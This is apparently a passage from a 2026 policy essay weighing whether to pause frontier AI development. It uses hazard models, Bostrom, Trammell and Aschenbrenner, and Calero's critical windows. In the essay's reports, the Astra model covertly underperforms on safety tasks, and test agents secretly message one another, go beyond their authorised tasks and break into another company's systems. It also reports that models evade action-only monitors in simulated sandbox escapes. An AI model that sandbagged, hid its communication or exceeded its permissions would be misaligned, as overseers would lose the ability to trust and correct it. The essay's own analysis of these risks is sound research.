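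Outsiders cannot fully check this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and pointed out that METR does not think AI can yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

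Doubling the speed of progress halves the time available to respond to each new problem. A company that needs eleven weeks to investigate a fault, as OpenAI did with Astra, would see as much progress in that time as it used to see in 22 weeks. People would also understand less of what was going on. Christiano expects that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for humans to follow, so people will have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* argues that AI companies have effectively admitted they will have to hand safety work to AI once it can improve itself. Because Astra covertly underperformed on safety tasks, this reliance on AI is a strong reason to consider this stage more dangerous than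 earlier ones.

### Christiano's next three years

Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks only for himself, said on November 9 that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He was giving the first of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that a person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. He would put the chance of a takeover at roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects them to be more careful, but still considers the risk exceptionally high.

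Christiano stresses that no model or historical record can supply the probability of a catastrophic loss of control, so any estimate is subjective. His own estimates have changed. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) also records Christiano's estimate that developers have about a one in three chance of building superintelligence within a year if they do not slow down.

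These numbers are large by Carlsmith's standard. On the stricter figure, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it removed at least a quarter of the year's danger at 4%, or a tenth at 10%.

Christiano's September figures also imply that the hazard will rise, from about 0.34% a month in the first year to about 0.51% a month in the next two. He said in Toronto that much of the risk lies further out, and BetaKit reports that he sees no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years. So nothing in his forecast suggests that 2030 would be a safer year to build superintelligence than 2028. He seems unwilling to forecast more than three years ahead, so his figures don't support a pause that simply lasts until the three years are up.

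He gives two kinds of evidence, one of which concerns what models try to do. He thinks current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. In his view, the July incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

A year ago, models did acceptable work on fewer than 2% of a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. They now do so on about 40%. Christiano also argues that AI produced more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and asks what would happen if machine learning sped up in the same way. He grants that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power. Checking a proof by computer takes little computing power, but checking an idea about training often requires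 a large experiment. Even so, he said he now put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, with low confidence, up from 50% two months earlier.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as having long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. His change of mind is therefore more informative than the same warning from someone who has always expected disaster, but it is still one person's judgement of evidence that other experts have also seen.

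### What kept the risk low in mid-2026

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Three METR researchers checked its reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it redacted nothing.

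I̶f limited capabilities are what keeps the risk low, the risk will rise as companies succeed at their main business.

 

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's best tests of this ability no longer help much because its models now score near the top.

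Once models are capable enough to cause serious harm, the obvious safeguard is monitoring. OpenAI found that if its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, had been running in July, they would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when researchers ask them to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. This test measured whether models could escape undetected, not whether they would try without being told to. The institute thinks no other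 method can yet fully replace reading visible reasoning, so with later models, developers may not get the day's warning that OpenAI could have had in July.

### What companies and the US government have already stopped

| Halt | What it restricted | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, June 12 | Access to Anthropic's two most advanced models | 19 days | The models returned on July 1 |
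| OpenAI, early July | Hacking tests | A few days | Staff rebuilt the affected system |
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Some frontier training, including some for GPT-6 Astra | Two weeks | OpenAI tightened isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Its largest training run | Until August 28 | OpenAI restarted it under new safety requirements |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No release | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

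OpenAI's first halt in July achieved very little. The agents' activity had caused an outage, so the security team closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the system and restarted the tests. The people in charge did not know that agents had been sending one another messages. By July 8 the agents had a new way to send them, and two days later they turned to Hugging Face. When an alert exposed the activity on July 19, OpenAI began stopping the tests again, locked away the research model's weights and delayed its frontier training.

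OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the training pause to the July incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level until it had worked out further safeguards, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. The company also halted some "internal activities" with Astra, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), which US congressman Ted Lieu's office posted. Danger prompted these halts, but they would have failed the empty-pause test, since OpenAI ended them because of the work it had done in the meantime.

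The other two halts kept finished models from the public. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra included more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its models.

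Anthropic has not announced a training pause like OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic argued its guardrails already prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause. Less than a month later, Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the July incident had happened to it. In a reply that Zvi reprints, he also points to a costly delay of Anthropic's own, saying the company had Mythos-class models in February but offered them only to selected partners until June so that many companies could secure their systems first.

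### Whether the incidents are evidence of danger

Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compares the incidents to crash tests of cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic braking, which would predict many deaths but wouldn't show that cars are inherently unsafe. OpenAI's results partly support this comparison. When the company repeated the hacking tests with the instructions and software that surround its public product, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

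The comparison to crash tests fails because crash tests happen behind barriers, whereas these tests damaged a company that had no part in them. Developers also have to study their most capable models before they know which safeguards those models need, so running a powerful model with few safeguards is a normal part of development and will happen again with stronger models.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from AI as Normal Technology, makes a more careful version of the objection. It argues that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that controlling more capable agents will take new research and investment. It expresses cautious optimism that control can keep up. On that view, the industry needs better precautions more than it needs to avoid a particular period, and a pause need last only until those precautions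 are in place. OpenAI restarted its largest run about six weeks after it discovered the July activity.

In July, AI agents chasing a test score broke into another company's systems, although nobody had told them to. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. The dangerous-period argument doesn't depend on whether they did, and the article agrees that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

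### Warnings that come too late or too early

People may recognise a dangerous period only when it is over. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Anthropic took until August to notice an incident from January, which it found in transcripts that its first search had missed.

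In both cases, though, the evidence existed before anyone acted on it, which is a reason to decide in advance what will trigger a halt. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Astra's training pause also followed from a threshold OpenAI had set beforehand, and the company acted on preliminary evidence. But a company can change its own thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research between its last two risk reports, and METR's doubts concern that same area. A trigger also works only if somebody can measure whether the model has reached it, which becomes harder as models score near the maximum on tests and less of their reasoning is visible.

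Warning too early can also do harm. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei blames some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 for demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable and helped to polarise the issue of AI risk. Warnings with dates are especially easy to discredit. Many people will conclude that Amodei was wrong if nothing terrible happens by September 2027, and that Christiano was wrong if nothing terrible happens by late 2029.

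That conclusion would often be unfair. Suppose someone thinks the three-year risk is equally likely to be 15%, as Christiano estimated in September, or 1%. Even if the 15% figure is right, there is an 85% chance that the three years pass without a catastrophe. After three quiet years, this person should still give the 15% figure a probability of about 46%. A warning about capabilities is easier to check. Evaluators could test in a simulated network whether agents can build the kind of botnet that Amodei fears, without waiting for an attack.

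Fist and Khan recommend measures that would have little downside if the alarm proves false, such as making companies disclose more about automated AI research and improving the government's ability to understand it. They also think waiting is politically dangerous, because if serious harm comes first, politicians will be under pressure to act quickly and may choose something as blunt as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres.

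## Does a pause remove a danger or only postpone it?

If people pause AI development before a dangerous stage and later resume, they will still have to go through that stage, so the pause makes them safer only if something has changed in the meantime. The pause itself also carries risk, because people have to live with the AI systems that already exist.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

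In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. As the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, a state risk comes from being in a particular situation and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid of a certain size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, and it doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. Building the first superintelligence is perhaps the clearest example. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes it as a spike in risk that probably ends, because either the catastrophe happens or the new system can prevent all later ones.

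State risks are a reason to hurry out of the dangerous situation, while step risks are not in themselves a reason to hurry or to wait.

Developing AI in stages involves two kinds of danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) defines state hazard as the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, since each month of use gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. In Gan's analysis, step hazard depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Gan compares the two to a mountain expedition, where each day spent high up is dangerous and so is each stretch climbed. Climbers who stop to rest avoid the danger of climbing but not the danger of being high up.

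The attack on Hugging Face in July was an example of a state hazard. OpenAI had already trained the models and was testing them, so halting new training on July 1 would not have prevented it.

### Adding up the risk of a pause

Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 0.01 a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 after a year. The probability of a catastrophe is slightly lower, because a catastrophe can happen only once. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so 0.12 corresponds to a probability of about 11%, and a probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386.

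The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. It covers 18 months of full-speed development, from the Automated Coder (an AI that fully automates software engineering) to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many people would consider the figure far too high. Gan cites a forecasting group's estimate of a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. The high figure is useful here because it makes the effects of a pause easy to see.

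Now suppose that developers halt for d months. Call the hazard during each of those months w, so the halt itself adds wd. Call the cumulative hazard of all later development H. If research during the halt lowers that hazard at a rate of m a month, a fraction e^(−md) of it is left when development resumes. The total is

wd + He^(−md).

The table applies this to a 12-month halt with a hazard of 0.01 a month and a later hazard of 1.386. The figures for the halt are invented.

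| Case | Hazard during the halt | Hazard of later development | Total hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 75% |
| Research halves the later hazard every six months | 0.12 | 0.347 | 0.467 | about 37% |
| Nobody learns anything | 0.12 | 1.386 | 1.506 | about 78% |
| Nobody learns anything, but 0.3 of the later hazard came from circumstances that pass within the year | 0.12 | 1.086 | 1.206 | about 70% |

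With good research, the pause halves the risk. If nobody learns anything and circumstances stay the same, it raises the risk slightly, because people spend an extra year exposed to existing systems and then go through the same development. Gan proves that a pause of any length raises the risk if nobody learns anything during it and existing systems carry some hazard.

The formula slightly understates the benefit of research because it keeps w constant. Safety research would probably make existing models safer too, as Gan's fuller model allows. If the hazard during the halt fell at the same rate as the later hazard, the 37% would be about 34%. The twelve-month length is arbitrary, and a shorter or longer halt could do better.

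Even modest research progress would make this halt worthwhile, because the research only has to reduce the later hazard by more than 0.12, or about 9%. Research that halved the hazard every seven and a half years would be just about enough.

For someone who puts the risk of development at 10%, H is only about 0.105, which is less than the 0.12 that the halt adds, so no amount of research would make the halt worthwhile. But a person that optimistic about future models would probably also put the risk from existing ones well below 0.01 a month. The most important factor is therefore the danger of waiting relative to the danger of going on.

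### When a halt helps even if nobody learns anything

The last case in the table passes the empty-pause test. The halt is worthwhile because 0.3 of later hazard disappears by itself, more than the 0.12 that waiting adds. A confrontation between two governments could be such a case if it were sure to end within the year.

None of the periods that people called dangerous in 2026 clearly has this property. Neither Amodei nor Christiano gives a date when the danger will end, and AI will take over AI research whenever developers get that far, even if they pause for a year first.

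Avoiding a dangerous period therefore justifies a pause on its own only if the danger comes from temporary circumstances or from the speed of development. Otherwise people need to learn or build something during the pause, and the argument becomes one for buying time. The danger of a period still matters, because the same research removes more danger when there is more to remove. It can also help people decide when to pause, even if it doesn't justify a pause by itself.

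Circumstances can also get worse during a pause. If a careless rival overtakes an unusually careful leading company during the year, the later hazard goes up, and research has to make up for that too.

A permanent halt would avoid the later hazard altogether. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he prefers a moratorium to a pause, because a pause implies that development automatically resumes, while a moratorium leaves society to decide whether to resume. But even a permanent halt wouldn't make existing systems safe. At 0.01 a month, their hazard would add up to 1.386 in about eleven and a half years, so people would have to reduce it in some other way.

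If existing systems are the main danger, halting the training of new ones does nothing to reduce it. The crude halt that the AI Futures Project describes, in which companies use all their compute to serve customers, could even increase the danger, since more copies of existing models would be running. Withdrawing existing models might reduce it. The US government withdrew two of Anthropic's models in June, and OpenAI withdrew its own research model in July. But a company can't withdraw a stolen copy, and researchers who lose access to a model can't learn from it.

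### Whether faster progress is more dangerous

If the danger comes from speed, people might gain from slowing down even if they learned nothing extra. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner work out when this is true. They separate the risk that comes from having a certain level of technology from the risk that comes from progress.

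If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, each level adds risk in proportion to the time spent there, so faster progress lowers the total. A permanent halt would then keep the hazard above zero forever, and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The danger in any one year might be lower than today, but people would have to relive the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs, and if they replayed the century often enough, they would presumably destroy themselves.

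They add that growth can make people safer, because richer people gain less from an extra dollar of consumption and place more value on staying alive, so they will give up more for safety. The hazard could then rise at first and fall later. In one simulation, suddenly advancing all technology by ten years raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%. This is an argument for growth, but it gives little reason to think that a one-year delay would greatly reduce the chance of survival.

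If the danger comes from progress, the answer depends on how steeply the danger per month rises with the speed of development. Developing twice as fast halves the time spent on each stretch of progress. If it also doubles the danger per month, the total danger stays the same. If it quadruples the danger per month, developing at half speed halves the total. If it raises the danger per month by only 41%, developing at half speed raises the total by 41%. Nobody has measured which of these is closest for AI. The economist Charles Jones, in a model of technology as Russian roulette, assumes in effect that speed makes no difference, because each new invention carries a fixed risk whenever it arrives.

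There are reasons to think the danger does rise steeply with the speed of AI development. Some faults take a long time to explain, as Astra's did, and the faster progress is, the more new models companies will train on top of a fault before anyone understands it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points to solutions that are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress becomes explosive, such as agreements to share power and improvements to slow-moving institutions. Mathematical models don't settle the matter. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), faster growth raises the hazard of extinction in a world run by AI that does nothing to reduce such risks, but this is because the model assumes that the hazard rises with consumption.

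Even if speed is dangerous, going slowly is dangerous too, because it leaves people exposed for longer at each level of capability. Suppose half of the total hazard of 1.386 is state hazard and half is step hazard, as Gan assumes in one scenario. If step hazard doesn't depend on speed and nobody learns anything extra, developing at half speed doubles the state hazard and raises the total to about 2.08, or a probability of 87.5%. If the danger from progress per unit of time quadruples with each doubling of speed, half speed halves the step hazard but still doubles the state hazard, so it lowers the total risk only if state hazard makes up less than a third of the original total.

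The argument from speed also supports a slowdown better than it supports a halt. If developers stop for a year and then resume at their old pace, they go through every later stage as fast as they would have without the pause. They might go even faster if they have accumulated more chips and better methods during the pause. To remove the danger of speed, people would have to limit the pace after development resumes.

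A revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* is more favorable to growth. In its abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive "and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a column for business executives, quotes their argument that this rate stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. The column concludes that pausing only prolongs people's exposure to danger.

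The economics doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the result concerns the growth of all technology together, and a pause in frontier AI would hold back one technology while medicine, computer security and law carried on. In their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which speeding up one kind of progress is disastrous. The hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that improves over time, however fast technology advances. If technology grows slowly enough, civilization has some chance of surviving forever, and if it grows too fast, the chance is zero. People who want to buy time for AI safety believe the real world is like this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that the effect of acceleration is ambiguous when the danger comes from developing technology, and that their optimistic results assume governments respond well to risk.

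A commenter on the *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* thread argues that if the risk today is low and the peak ahead is very high, growing through the peak might be worse than staying at today's level. Someone who cares only about the very long run should still want to get past the peak eventually, because even a low constant risk makes catastrophe almost certain in the end. But that could be a long time away, since a constant risk of 0.1% a year would give civilization an expected future of about a thousand years.

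### What postponing a catastrophe is worth

The probability of a catastrophe doesn't reflect when it happens, and most people would rather die later than sooner. A pause could therefore be worthwhile even if nobody learned anything during it, because it would give people another year of life. This reason for avoiding a dangerous period would be separate from the argument for buying time.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the harm of such a delay only to people who are alive now. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, rather than to playing Russian roulette. He supposes that people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 with it if medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On those figures, launching it at once would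 lengthen the average life even with a 97% chance that it killed everybody.

Bostrom's figures can also show what a one-year halt is worth. Suppose that existing systems are harmless, nobody learns anything during the halt, and the risk from later development is 75% with or without it. The halt gives almost everyone one more year of life, but about 0.75% of people die during it, and each of them loses a one-in-four chance of living for another 1,400 years. The average loss across everyone is about 2.6 years, so the halt does more harm than good. If AI would add only 100 years, the average loss would be about 0.2 years and the halt would be clearly worthwhile. The gain and the loss are equal if AI would add about 530 years.

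The value of postponement therefore depends on what people expect from AI if all goes well, and on how much they care about the distant future. Bostrom finds that people who discount future years should generally be willing to wait longer, because the centuries they might gain count for less. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years in present terms, and postponement is clearly the better choice. He adds that discounting can have the opposite effect if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, since impatient people would want that better life sooner.

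Postponement is much less attractive if existing systems are dangerous. With a hazard of 0.01 a month during the halt, the two sides balance at about 31 years instead of 530. People would give up 11% of their chance of reaching a good future, and one extra year rarely makes up for that.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds a case for acceleration in Bostrom's paper and calls it abhorrent. He is 58 and thinks about his chances of reaching 65 without being killed by AI. That is reasonable, and a few years' postponement could be worth a lot to someone who doesn't expect to live for centuries. But for someone who cares mainly about whether civilization survives, a pause in which nobody learns anything and no danger passes is worth almost nothing, because it only delays the same catastrophe.

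### Other dangers that continue meanwhile

During a pause, the world also remains exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats that could destroy civilization without AI, some of which a safe superintelligence might have prevented. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman describing the alternative to making advanced AI go well as "we wait for the asteroid to hit". But natural disasters are a poor reason to hurry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of one wiping out humanity is below one in 870,000 per year.

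Dangers that people create are a better reason not to pause. Scott Alexander, quoted in the same article as Altman, puts the chance that humanity will be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a century without AI at more than 50%. Spread evenly over the century, a 50% chance is a hazard of about 0.007 (0.7%) a year. Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% a year for civilization is much lower. Even with Alexander's figure, a 12-month halt would add only about 0.007 from these dangers to the 0.12 from existing systems in the example. Research would then have to lower the later hazard by about 9.2% instead of 8.7% to make the halt worthwhile. Over a pause of several decades, the other dangers would add up to a serious risk.

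*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with all other threats combined, and to raise it if AI is comparatively safe. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) recommends waiting as long as safety work improves the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than other dangers reduce the chance of surviving until then. If other dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year and the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, this rule implies waiting until the AI risk is down to about 1%.

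Binder points out that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. Under the same rule, a government that thought it had a 1% chance of being destroyed each year would launch at an AI risk of about 9%. Governments that feel threatened therefore have a reason to be less patient than would be best for everyone.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom judged the dangers of waiting to be low compared with the danger of taking the step to AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, includes an objection. Nobody has seen any sign of alien civilizations, which suggests that something nearly always prevents life from spreading across the stars. An AI that destroyed its makers and then spread would be just as visible as they would have been, so it can't explain the lack of signs. If the obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it is probably something else, and may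 come before advanced AI. But the obstacle could equally lie in the past, for example in the difficulty of life getting started, in which case the lack of signs isn't evidence about the dangers of waiting.

The rest of the world also keeps changing during a pause. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of the movement against nuclear power. Energy demand kept growing, so delaying nuclear power unintentionally led people to burn more coal. Similarly, a halt to frontier AI development would not stop advances in biotechnology that make it easier to engineer a virus, and might hold back AI tools for detecting one. The hazard of waiting could then rise during a long pause even if every existing AI system behaved well.

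## Should a pause begin now or wait for more capable AI?

A pause helps mostly through what people learn or build during it, so its value depends on when it starts. Six months of research on next year's models may teach people more than the same time spent on today's, but next year may be too late to stop. People who agree that frontier AI development should stop at some point have disagreed about the date since at least 2023.

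### The case for waiting

In the 2023 debate that Scott Alexander described on Astral Codex Ten, nobody would defend a simple six-month halt, partly because most people expected companies to need longer than that to prepare their next big training run anyway. Some participants preferred what Alexander called a surgical pause, timed for right before someone builds dangerous AI. They argued that alignment researchers work better with more advanced AI to experiment on, so if a pause can last only six months, it should come then.

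The right length of a surgical pause depends on how far behind the competition is. If Western companies were on the verge of dangerous AI and China was two years away, they could stop for almost two years and still finish first. Alexander pointed out the obvious problem that people might not know when dangerous AI is close or how large the lead is. Supporters recommended very cautious guesses about both. Alexander thought the idea was more a plea for some strategy than a worked-out plan, though it did suggest that 2023 was the wrong time to stop.

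A researcher at a major AI laboratory, writing anonymously in the same debate, proposed a conditional pause. Regulators would decide in advance which abilities make a model too risky and would test for them. A company whose model tested as too risky would have to stop improving it until it had strong evidence that the feared harm wouldn't happen. For example, a company might have to stop once its model could do, with 80% reliability, 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and keep running without human help.

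The anonymous researcher thought a conditional pause would probably allow more time for safety research than an immediate halt, because governments would be willing to stop for longer once the evidence of danger was easier to see. The researcher also thought it would be easier to agree on, because most people can accept a rule against building very dangerous systems and nobody would have to give up something they were already doing. The researcher granted that an immediate halt is simpler to explain, harder for companies to game, and less likely to come too late, but considered these advantages fairly minor.

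The prediction about political will has partly come true. The July incident led OpenAI to pause some of its training, and according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), two thirds of Americans now think AI is moving too fast. But Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in November, reports that the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

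Companies' own conditional promises also have a mixed record. OpenAI acted on its threshold for hacking ability in the summer, but in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's safety framework has since 2025 allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. A conditional pause that companies can call off when a competitor does this will probably fail when competition is most intense.

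Since 2023, the argument for waiting has come to depend more on AI assistants. If AI will do most of the alignment research, as Carlsmith and Kwa expect, a pause is worth much more once AI can do that research well. One participant in a 2026 discussion guessed it might be worth ten times as much. Bostrom's paper on timing goes furthest. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to move quickly to AI with roughly human abilities and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Because his model counts only people alive now, it makes early delay look worse than it would to someone who cares mainly about future generations.

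### Critical windows and overhang

Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) gives the most detailed argument against an early pause. Calero calls the range of capability just before AI becomes dangerous the critical window. Safety work achieves the most there, because researchers can experiment on models that almost have the worrying abilities and can get the most help from AI. A slowdown should therefore maximise the useful work people do inside the window, not just the time spent there, because more time also lets thieves steal the models and other developers match them.

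An early pause doesn't lengthen the critical window and may shorten it because of overhang. During the pause, companies can't train more capable models, but manufacturers keep improving chips and researchers keep finding more efficient methods. When the pause ends, the same money buys a much more capable model than before. Training runs become more profitable, so investors put in more money, and for a while progress is faster than it would have been without the pause.

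To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the critical window is six units of capability wide and AI normally advances one unit a month.

| What developers do | Time inside the window |
|---|---|
| Continue at normal speed | 6 months |
| Halt for six months before the window, then continue at normal speed | 6 months |
| Halt for six months before the window, then advance at 1.5 units a month because of overhang | 4 months |
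| Advance at half speed inside the window | 12 months |
| Halt for six months in the middle of the window, then advance at 1.5 units a month | 11 months |

A six-month halt and a slowdown to half pace inside the window each delay AI by at most six months, but halting early wastes the delay. A halt in the middle of the window does almost as well as the slowdown, so timing matters more here than the choice between halting and slowing. Calero accepts that the best policy might combine them by slowing as the window approaches, pausing for a while inside it, and then letting capabilities grow slowly.

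He still prefers a slowdown that regulators can adjust, because nobody knows exactly where the window begins. If a halt comes too early, researchers are left with models that aren't very useful to them, and they can't locate the window by moving closer to it. The window can also move. After enough time at one level of capability, researchers will have learned most of what they can from those models and will need slightly better ones to make further progress.

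Developers eventually use up the overhang. Suppose the early halt leaves them three units behind what better chips and methods would have allowed. If they then advance 1.5 units a month instead of one, they close the gap by half a unit a month. They catch up after six months, having advanced nine units. A window that begins more than nine units after the restart is therefore as long as it would have been without the halt. An early halt does the most harm if it ends just before the window begins.

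The example also gives no value to research outside the window, which is too harsh. The early halt with overhang adds six months of research before the window and removes two months inside it, so it is worthwhile if a month of early research achieves more than a third as much as a month in the window. If late research is ten times as valuable, the early halt is a mistake. But OpenAI spent eleven weeks investigating Astra's poor work on safety tasks without finding the cause, so researchers already have questions about current models that they haven't had time to answer. It would be surprising if work on those questions were worth only a tenth as much as work inside the window.

 

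People also disagree about whether a pause would create much overhang. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026), a pseudonymous opponent of pausing, argues that rapidly growing investment is the main short-term cause of AI progress and that investment depends on momentum. On this view, a pause would frighten investors and probably cause an AI winter, a long period of little funding and slow progress, so there would be no sudden jump at the end. Calero thinks a slowdown of about five years could have a milder effect. Companies would buy fewer chips, which would slow chip progress because manufacturers improve chips partly by making a lot of them. He expects a six-month pause to create the full six months of overhang.

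According to wolajacy, an AI winter would be a disaster because never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, but someone who wants decades for safety research would welcome one. Either way, the objection that an early pause leads to a sudden jump in AI capabilities gets weaker as the pause gets longer.

Calero is uncertain whether any slowdown is or ever will be desirable, but he lists conditions in which a full pause could be right. For example, the danger might appear suddenly at some level of capability, there might be no good warning signs of where it begins, or research might be nearly as productive well before the danger as it is close to it. By these conditions, a full pause is more reasonable if developers can't tell how close they are to a dangerous model.

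### The case for starting now

In June 2026 Katja Grace, known for her surveys of AI researchers, replied to four common reasons for pausing later. The first is that pausing at the last possible moment would give safety researchers the best AI to work with. Grace argued that nobody can stop AI development at a precise moment, since any pause would take a while to put in place and AI would keep getting more dangerous in the meantime.

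How long it would take to arrange a pause depends on who has to agree. A participant in the 2023 debate pointed out that countries take years to begin talks on nuclear arms and another three or four years to reach a treaty. Some readers of Grace's argument thought one government could act much faster, citing the US government's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June. One guessed that simply ordering the largest American laboratories to stop would get most of the way to a proper pause. But withdrawing a model from customers is easier than stopping research inside a company, and an emergency order would come only after people had recognised the emergency. The reader who made the guess still agreed that people should work on a pause as soon as possible.

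Another reason for waiting is that people might tolerate only a few months of pausing, which an early pause would use up. Grace expects an early pause to make later ones easier, because she thinks a major obstacle is the feeling that a pause is impossible, which a successful one would remove. An early pause would also let governments build the necessary machinery and practise using it, so that they aren't trying something so important for the first time when it matters most.

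One reader objected that if one company or country pauses now while others continue, it uses up months of its lead over rivals that it won't have later. This is a good objection to stopping alone, but a much weaker one to a pause that all the leading developers join. Even a country that stops alone might lose less than a month of its lead for each month of pause, because its rivals learn from its models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work.

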